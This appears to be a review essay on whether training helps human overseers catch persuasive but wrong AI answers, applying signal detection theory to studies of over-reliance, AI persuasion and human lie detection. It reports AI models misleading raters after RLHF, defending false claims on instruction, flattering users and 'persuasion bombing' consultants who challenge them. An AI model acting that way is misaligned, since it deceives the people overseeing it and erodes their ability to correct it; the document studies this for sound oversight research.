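# Training people to recognize deceptive or persuasive but wrong AI arguments

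## What would it mean for training to work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions in ordinary language can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a correct one, and people who lack the expertise to check the answer may accept it because the argument is persuasive. Researchers have tried to prepare overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system's answer is correct or acceptable, with lessons on misleading tactics, advance warnings, practice, and checking procedures. Such training works if it helps people tell wrong answers from correct ones, but showing that it does is harder than it sounds.

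Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people recruited online about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The wrong one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then dropped it as not viable. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, was told to defend the wrong statement. It argued that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic airliner, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false, because the British-French jet Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A reader who has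 never heard of Concorde cannot see that from the argument, and the participants had been told not to look anything up.

That passage comes from a debate in which a second copy of the model argued for the true statement. In another arm of the experiment, 80 people had a single adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. These people picked the correct statement 51.25% of the time before the exchange and 48.75% of the time after it. Both figures are close to chance, and the change was not statistically significant. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The accuracy figures pool truthful and untruthful advisers, so they do not show how often people accepted a wrong argument.

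### Who the overseers are

Some overseers rate answers that developers then use to train a model, so their mistakes affect what the model learns. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. Raters approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained using a second model that had learned to imitate human approval, and 65% afterwards, although the model had barely improved at the task. The raters' overall error rate, which also counts correct answers they rejected, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%.

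Other overseers are judges in experiments like the one on supersonic flight, and others are professionals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. European law already requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in service, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, so the arm with a single adviser is closer to ordinary use than the debate.

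Scalable oversight is the research problem of how people (or weaker AI models) can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets the strict requirement that a method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Most proposals change the supervision procedure, for instance by having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers often test these proposals with sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system on a task and both are measured against an expert's judgement. Training instead tries to change the person, while the AI system and the procedure stay the same.

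### Knowledge, trust and decisions

A course on misleading AI arguments could teach people the tactics, so that they can name invented statistics as a warning sign and pass a quiz on them. It could lower their trust in AI, as measured by a questionnaire. Or it could change their decisions about whether to accept particular answers. Only a change in decisions can stop people from accepting wrong answers, and neither knowledge nor distrust guarantees better decisions. Someone can know that language models make up statistics and still be unable to tell whether a particular statistic is made up.

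Trust is an equally unreliable guide to whether training worked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argues that trust ratings do not reveal whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. A person who trusts a very accurate system and agrees with everything it produces will score well but miss all of its mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that people also rely on systems they distrust, because they are short of time or want to reduce their workload. The paper therefore treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. One of its examples is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently.

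Participants who finish a course knowing more tactics and trusting AI less may not be better at judging answers. Their lower trust may even do harm if it leads them to reject good answers.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how people pick a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, out of noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that overseers are of little use unless they reliably detect errors.

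In this picture, every answer gives the judge some impression of wrongness, perhaps from an odd figure or a step that does not follow. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the overlap is large because some correct answers look strange and some wrong ones look flawless. The judge rejects an answer when the impression passes a threshold. The verdicts therefore depend on the judge's discernment and response bias. Discernment, which Langer and colleagues call sensitivity, is how far apart the impressions from wrong and correct answers are. Response bias is the judge's general tendency to accept or reject answers, whether or not they are correct, and it depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

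Measuring them takes two rates. A hit is the rejection of a wrong answer, and the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. A false alarm is the rejection of a correct answer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The standard formulas are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 10% is −1.28 and z of 70% is 0.52. The measure of discernment, d', is zero when the judge rejects wrong and correct answers equally often, in which case the verdicts carry no information. The measure of response bias, c, is positive when the judge leans towards accepting answers and negative when the judge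 leans towards rejecting them. For convenience, both formulas assume that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, which is at best roughly true of real judges.

Papers differ in which response they label a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but does not change d'.

### A worked example

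Suppose a judge sees 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Before training, the judge rejects 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. The judge therefore catches 10 wrong answers and accepts 72 correct ones, for 82 right verdicts and a d' of 1.28.

A course that improves discernment might raise the hit rate to 70% and leave the false-alarm rate at 10%. The judge then catches 14 wrong answers and accepts 72 correct ones, for 86 right verdicts and a d' of 1.81. A course that only makes the judge more suspicious could produce the same hit rate by lowering the threshold for rejecting an answer, but the false-alarm rate would then rise to about 22%. The judge would accept only 62 of the 80 correct answers, for 76 right verdicts, and d' would stay at 1.28 because the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

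| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c | Right verdicts if 20 of 100 are wrong | Right verdicts if 50 of 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 | 70 |
| Sharper discernment | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86 | 80 |
| More suspicion only | 70% | about 22% | 1.28 | 0.12 | 76 | about 74 |

A test with only wrong answers would give the two courses the same score, since both raise the hit rate from 50% to 70%. Distinguishing them requires a mixed test, with both correct and wrong answers. Studies of inoculation (a warning together with a weakened, refuted example of a misleading argument) have the same problem if they show participants only misinformation.

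The untrained judge is hypothetical but realistic. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after replacing some of the scores with others at least two points off on a five-point scale. Participants were told to verify the scores rather than copy them, but did not know that some errors were planted. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. They therefore had some discernment and a marked lean towards acceptance. (Lie-detection researchers use the term "truth bias" for a similar tendency to judge messages as honest more often than the evidence warrants.) Participants caught larger errors more often, with a hit rate of 29% when the planted score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. The study is small,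 and a single researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, so the exact values deserve little weight.

### How the share of wrong answers can decide a study's verdict

In the last column of the table, the judges have the same habits as before, but half of the answers are wrong. The untrained judge gets 70 verdicts right and the sharper judge gets 80. The judge who is only more suspicious gets about 74, four more than the untrained judge. With the earlier set of answers, the same suspicion led to six fewer right verdicts than no training.

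Whether the added suspicion helps depends on the base rate, the share of answers in the set that are wrong. It leads people to reject a further 20% of the wrong answers and a further 12% or so of the correct ones. At these rates, it helps when more than about 38% of the answers are wrong and does harm when the share is lower.

Experiments tend to use AI advice that is wrong often enough for suspicion to improve accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that studies with a single AI adviser have had it defend the wrong answer half the time. Advice in practical tasks can be much better. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news headlines, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. A course that only made people warier could therefore appear to succeed in the laboratory and then lower accuracy in the clinic. A rise in the percentage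 of correct verdicts after training is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate, and d' is the safer measure to compare.

Shifting the threshold can also improve results only so much. If p is the base rate of wrong answers and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best threshold in theory is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d', where ln is the natural logarithm. For the untrained judge and a base rate of 20%, c is about 1.08, which means rejecting only a third of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones. This gives 83 right verdicts out of 100, one more than the judge gets already and three fewer than with sharper discernment. When wrong answers are this rare, the untrained judge is, if anything, too suspicious. Accepting every answer unread would give 80 right verdicts, compared with 76 for the more suspicious judge.

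Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one often do different amounts of harm, but the comparison so far counts them equally. At a base rate of 20%, the suspicion course catches four more wrong answers and rejects ten more correct ones. That trade is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times the harm of rejecting a correct one. A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans might accept it, but should understand that the course has made its staff more cautious, not better at spotting errors.

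### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Research on AI advice mostly uses other terms for these mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, so its rate is 100% minus the hit rate. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct AI answer, and its rate is the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, the untrained judge over-relies on 50% of the wrong answers and under-relies on 10% of the correct ones. Both courses cut over-reliance to 30%, but the suspicion course also more than doubles under-reliance and does not improve discernment. A study that reported only over-reliance would not show this. Such one-sided reporting is a real possibility, since 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured over-reliance as such and only 8 measured under-reliance.

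*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a person first decides correctly and then changes the decision after receiving wrong advice. This isolates the influence of the advice, since the AI did not mislead someone who already held the wrong view. But it requires a first decision, and an overseer may be unable to make a meaningful one when the task is beyond them. The wider definition is more useful for oversight because the overseer ends up accepting a wrong answer whether or not they were right at first.

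Under-reliance on an AI system can lead people to miss errors that it catches. Dong and colleagues describe a biology video that places the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system flagged the mistake, which all 12 human raters had let pass when working without its comments. One rater remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge. A rater who had learned to discount the system would have dismissed the only correct objection.

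People don't always start out too accepting, either. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person had already given an answer and the AI then disagreed. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the rates are 80% and 66%, which give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. People discerned poorly and leaned towards rejection, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues' raters showed. Part of the contrast is probably because Berger and colleagues' figures cover only disagreements, whereas the video raters, who had also given their own scores first, judged the AI's scores whether or not these matched their own. The tasks differed as well. One of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets concerned fake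 hotel reviews, which people identified with 51% accuracy on their own and the AI with 87%. According to Berger and colleagues' model, these people could have closed the gap just by taking the AI's advice more often, so a course that made them warier would have pushed them in the wrong direction.

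## Why do people accept wrong AI answers, and what signs could they be taught?

The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets tended to reject AI answers that contradicted their own, but people who can discuss a question with a chatbot tend to accept them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning problems and access to a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), whose questions tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. Futurism reported that in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

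This was a mixed test, in which participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the correct ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart (d' of about 0.62), but they leaned so far towards acceptance (c of about 1.14) that they accepted four out of five wrong answers. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it led them into an error. Time pressure, payment and feedback on each question changed how well people did overall, but a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy in every version of the experiment. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

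An overseer who cannot judge an answer can say so and pass it to someone else. AI advice seems to make people less willing to do this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined only 6%.

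Across the groups that had no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI. Other participants in that experiment gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Those with AI consulted it slightly less often than people without the incentive and got 17% right instead of 10%, but people with the same incentive and no AI got 33% right.

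Nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so they measured only over-reliance. The same readiness to follow the model would have raised scores if the model had been accurate. The researchers say nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

### People do not notice a bad record without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust an unreliable adviser after a few bad experiences. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser that was instructed to defend a particular answer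 and allowed to use false information. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. Participants knew only that they were talking to an adviser that "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

In the first four conversations, the adviser defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants had switched to the adviser's answer by the end of that conversation.

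| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser's answer in the last conversation | Adviser right four times out of four | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | Wrong for about half of participants | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | Wrong for about half of participants | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 of 420 students) | Yes | Always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
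| 3 (same group) | No | Always wrong | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser that kept getting it wrong. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Acceptance was lower in the third experiment because its last question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, while the first two experiments used questions participants were unsure about. Few overseers learn the correct answers promptly, because someone who already had them would not need the overseer's verdict.

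Jones and colleagues also tested how well people judged the argument itself, regardless of the adviser's record. In the last conversation of the first experiment, participants accepted 82% of the wrong answers and 76% of the correct ones, for a d' of about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. A larger analysis pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right. In the 677 of these with an AI adviser, participants accepted 71% of the wrong answers and 81% of the correct ones, for a d' of about 0.32 and a c of about 0.72.

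People's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones depended on how confident they were beforehand. In the researchers' statistical model, people who were 50% confident in their own answer would accept 82% of wrong answers and 83% of correct ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. At 90% confidence, the figures are 60% and 77%, which gives a d' (a measure of discrimination) of about 0.49. But people usually ask an AI system about things they are unsure of, and even confident people were often wrong. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Participants who said they had studied the subject were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, though the study did not establish whether they were better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

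Participants sometimes recognized that an adviser was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its last answer. In the second, which gave no feedback, participants rated the consistently correct adviser as less error-prone than the consistently wrong one, but were equally likely to follow either.

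A conversation can help people as well as mislead them. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint naming an answer. When the hint disagreed with them on the first four questions, which came without feedback, they adopted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. They leaned towards rejection about as much as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets and showed no sign of discernment. Participants who discussed the question with the adviser adopted 48% of the wrong answers and 81% of the correct ones, a d' of about 0.93. The arguments made them more accepting but also gave them something to judge, at least on questions they thought they knew. This result is less secure than the pooled one because the wrong answers all came from advisers that were always wrong. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants adopted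 59% of the wrong answers and 65% of the correct ones.

In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either other participants or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all conversations and the human advisers in 65%. In the last conversation, people accepted 63% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 78% of its correct ones, compared with 33% and 65% for human advisers. People were therefore worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones with GPT-5 (d' of about 0.44) than with human advisers (about 0.83). This difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a skilled advocate makes wrong and correct answers harder to tell apart.

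### What makes a wrong answer convincing

The largest experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people mostly by supplying a lot of information, and less by exploiting their personalities or emotions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a political position. They varied the models' instructions and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models that recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or used "deep canvassing", a technique built on long, sympathetic conversation, did worse than models given the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments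 to the individual added less than one point.

Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim, true or not, was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. An automated checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to focus on information. Under that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

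The same study shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also tested a system that generated at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models they had trained for conversation, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human approval made raters more likely to accept its wrong answers but barely improved its work.

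However, false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. Training models on examples of successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about five percentage points without changing how persuasive the models were. When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

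A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional charity canvassers. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. The AI systems moved people's political attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

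The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study did not pick out the false claims. When they were asked afterwards whether their partner had lied or made things up, their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to help oversight, since an overseer usually approves or rejects an answer straight away.

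These studies concern political positions with no agreed correct answer, so they cannot show how often people accepted a wrong conclusion. They do show that people feel informed by a dense argument whether or not its details are true, so an overseer's sense of being better informed by an answer is little evidence that it is right.

Questioning the model may produce still more information. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used a language model to analyze business decisions. When they challenged its analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".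 One of them, Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That is a strong conclusion to draw from the model's behavior alone. Judging how badly persuasion bombing damages oversight would also require data on how often it led consultants to accept wrong analyses and how often it rightly talked them out of a mistaken objection.

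Flattery may also help AI advisers persuade people. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in their 3,563 conversations, then looked for tactics associated with success when the adviser disagreed with the participant. Flattery, such as praise for the participant's logic, was associated with about 55% higher odds of success, and misleading statements had a similar association. But advisers may praise people who have already begun to agree, so the researchers also analyzed the adviser's opening message alone, adjusting for what the participant had written first. In that analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with odds about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the link may still have another explanation.

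### When is a sign worth teaching?

A tactic can make wrong answers convincing and still be useless as a warning sign if it is about as common in arguments for correct answers. The AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments used flattery in about a third of their conversations, and its frequency did not differ reliably between arguments for wrong answers and arguments for correct ones. Suppose a course teaches overseers to reject any answer that flatters them. The untrained judge from the earlier example accepts 10 wrong answers and 72 correct ones out of 100. If a third of each kind contain flattery, the new rule would catch about three more wrong answers but reject about 24 more correct ones, making the judge less accurate overall.

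A sign is worth teaching only if it is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is by dividing the share of wrong answers that show the sign by the share of correct answers that show it. An overseer who sees the sign can multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by this ratio. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, the odds are 1 to 4. A sign with a ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance that the answer is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means that the answer is more likely to be correct when the sign is present.

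Jones and colleagues' data allow this calculation for several signs, because their AI advisers defended wrong answers in about half of the conversations. The shares in the last three rows of the table are estimates based on the paper's odds ratios and on how common each tactic was overall.

| Sign in the AI's argument | Share of arguments for wrong answers | Share of arguments for correct answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is wrong, if 20% are wrong overall |
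|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs down from its answer | 8% | under 0.1% | over 100 | about 97% |
| False statement or faulty reasoning | 94% | 7% | about 13 | about 77% |
| Misleading statement | 68% | 5% | about 14 | about 77% |
| Acknowledges the user's view before correcting it | about 63% | about 51% | about 1.3 | about 24% |
| Appeals to a scientific or logical principle | about 26% | about 36% | about 0.7 | about 15% |
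| Uses mathematics | about 34% | about 57% | about 0.6 | about 13% |

The figure that makes false statements and faulty reasoning look like an excellent sign is partly true by definition. The label covered any argument that repeated the wrong answer as if it were true, which an adviser defending a wrong answer will usually do. The label also came from a language model that could tell much better than the participants which statements were false. An overseer who could recognize them as reliably would hardly need training. Even the two researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations by hand found misleading statements hard to spot, and they agreed less on this category than on any other.

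A sign must therefore also be visible to someone who does not know the answer. Invalid logic seems the best candidate, because a reader can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing whether the premises are true. But Jones and colleagues counted faulty reasoning together with false facts, so their figures do not show how common faulty reasoning is alone. Checking the logic would also miss many wrong answers, such as the argument about supersonic flight.

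A false detail does not prove that an answer is wrong either. The AI advisers made false statements in about 5% to 7% of their arguments for correct answers. Many of GPT-5's errors came from a question about whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest at this scale as about 0.15 mm, when it should be about 0.04 mm. An overseer who rejected the answer because of this error would have rejected a correct conclusion. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of their arguments for correct answers, so a false statement is much weaker evidence against an argument from a person.

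Evidence is mixed on whether dense detail is a sign of error. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 38% of GPT-4o's claims were wrong in information-heavy conversations, compared with 22% in its other conversations. Density was therefore a sign of false claims, at least when the researchers had told the model to produce a lot of information. This does not make it a sign of a false conclusion. Mathematics and general principles are also kinds of detail, and the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments used them more often when they were right. An overseer who had learned to distrust detailed arguments might reject the best-supported ones.

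Mathematics is an unreliable sign of a correct answer, though. On the rough figures in the table, rejecting every argument without mathematics would catch about two-thirds of the wrong answers but also reject more than two-fifths of the correct ones. How often an adviser used mathematics also depended heavily on the question, and the rule would be useless for history or law. An AI system can even produce wrong calculations that a non-expert cannot check.

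A confident tone is a poor warning sign if AI systems use it for almost everything. Shaw, as quoted by Wharton Executive Education, says that AI sounds confident and "carries few markers of doubt". In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than humans but also fewer hedges, such as "perhaps". Neither finding shows whether tone differs between wrong and correct answers, which a course would need to establish before teaching tone as a sign. If a model hedged more often when it was wrong, overseers could learn to watch for hedges rather than to distrust confidence.

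The evidence on emotional appeals is thinner still. They appeared among the model's replies to the consultants, but Jones and colleagues had no category for them. Their closest category was asking about the participant's own life or hobbies, which the AI advisers did more often when they agreed with the participant. None of the experiments described here shows that emotional appeals are commoner in wrong answers than in correct ones. A course can reasonably teach that an emotional appeal is no evidence for a conclusion, but it has no basis for teaching that such an appeal is evidence against one. (Research on human lying has a similar difficulty, because outward cues to deception are weak.)

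The evidence on escalation under challenge has the same gap. The summaries of the consultant study report that a model argued harder when users questioned it, but not whether it did so more often when it was wrong. A model should defend a correct answer, and good evidence offered in reply to a challenge looks much like escalation. If models escalate just as often when they are right, a consultant who treats escalation as a sign of error will reject sound analyses along with bad ones.

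An AI backing down is a more informative sign than an AI standing firm, and people can notice it without knowing the subject. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser backed down from a wrong answer in 8% of conversations and from a correct answer in only one of 1,467. The gap was larger when participants started out disagreeing with the adviser. Advisers defending a wrong answer then backed down in 11% of conversations, compared with 2.6% when participants started out agreeing.

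But this sign misses more than nine wrong answers in ten, and nearly half of the cases came from a single puzzle. In the puzzle, sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills a jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9. GPT-4.5 was assigned day 5 and often abandoned it because it could not defend that answer consistently. The sign may also be weaker in ordinary use. The researchers had instructed their advisers to hold a position, whereas a sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with users even when they are wrong, may abandon a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

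Signs can also disappear when developers replace a model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of its arguments for wrong answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while the rate of false statements stayed about the same. GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of its arguments for wrong answers, but GPT-5 did not back down in any of its 702 conversations. An overseer who had learned from GPT-4.5 to press a model until it gave up a wrong answer would have failed with GPT-5.

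## Does training help people catch human liars?

Reliable signs of deception are scarce in people too, although psychologists have spent decades looking for them and trying to teach them. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

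The judges identified 47% of lies (the hit rate) and mistook 39% of truths for lies (the false alarm rate). These rates give a d' of about 0.2, which means the judges could barely tell lies from truths, and a c of about 0.18, which means they leaned towards belief. Shown 50 lies and 50 truths, they would call about 57 of the 100 statements honest. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, measures this truth bias, mentioned earlier, as the share of all messages that people judge honest, and has always found it to be above one half.

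Truth bias looks worse in the laboratory than it is elsewhere. Experimenters usually make half of the statements lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this convention. Someone who deals mostly with honest people and believes nearly all of them will usually be right, so weakening truth bias is not an improvement in itself. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Bond and DePaulo found that people who judge credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

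### What the courses teach and how much they help

Some courses teach people to look for physical and vocal cues, such as fidgeting, fewer hand gestures, hesitation or a higher pitch. Others teach them to analyze what the speaker says. The best-known scheme, criteria-based content analysis, lists 19 features that are supposed to be more common in accounts of real experiences, such as a logical structure, remembered conversations, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. In a related approach, people look for mentions of sights, sounds, places and times. A third kind of course tells people after each judgement whether they were right. Many courses combine several of these methods. Among courses with a reported length, half took 30 minutes or less.

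Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group, 3,614 participants in all. Most were students, who typically judged about 20 recorded statements. The studies scored accuracy in different ways, so Hauch and colleagues converted each result into a common unit, g:

g = J × (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) / standard deviation

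The standard deviation describes how much individuals within the groups differ, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The g statistic compares trained people with untrained people, whereas d' compares a judge's reactions to lies and truths.

The average g for overall accuracy was 0.331. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people. This reflects only a small gain in accuracy, because people differ little in their ability to detect lies and most of the variation in their scores is due to chance. When everyone judges 20 statements and is right about half the time, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that standard deviation, a g of 0.331 equals about four points, which fits the improvement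 of four or five points that Levine (2018) draws from the training literature in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*.

Courses on what speakers say had the largest effect, with a g of 0.653, or perhaps seven percentage points. Courses on body language and voice had a g of 0.276, feedback alone 0.189, and combinations 0.336. Courses of up to 20 minutes had no detectable effect, while those lasting between 20 minutes and an hour had a g of 0.391. Lectures and videos without written instructions did not help either, possibly because participants could not go back over the material. These comparisons are rough, since the courses differed in many ways at once.

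The 22 published studies also had a higher average g (0.371) than the eight unpublished ones (0.202). This may be one reason why an earlier meta-analysis, by Driskell in 2012, put the benefit of training at 0.50, since it covered only 16 studies, all published. Hauch and colleagues found 13 other studies that Driskell had left out, and the average for those was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also objected that Driskell had counted some untrained groups several times, once for each course compared with them. But Driskell had repeated the analysis with a single combined result for each study and got 0.54, so the missing studies seem more likely to explain the higher estimate. Driskell did not analyze lies and truths separately.

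### Better at lies, or just more suspicious?

Only 11 of the 30 studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. The results depended on what people were taught to look for.

| Courses compared with no training | Gain in accuracy on lies (g) | Gain in accuracy on truths (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 studies | 0.422 | 0.060 |
| Courses on signs of lying (6 studies) | 0.550 | −0.050 |
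| Courses on signs of truthfulness (4 studies) | 0.246 | 0.784 |

Courses on signs of lying helped people recognize lies but not truths. Courses on signs of truthfulness mostly helped them recognize truths. The effect of these courses on recognizing lies was borderline statistically significant, so Hauch and colleagues say in their summary that the courses improved only accuracy on truths.

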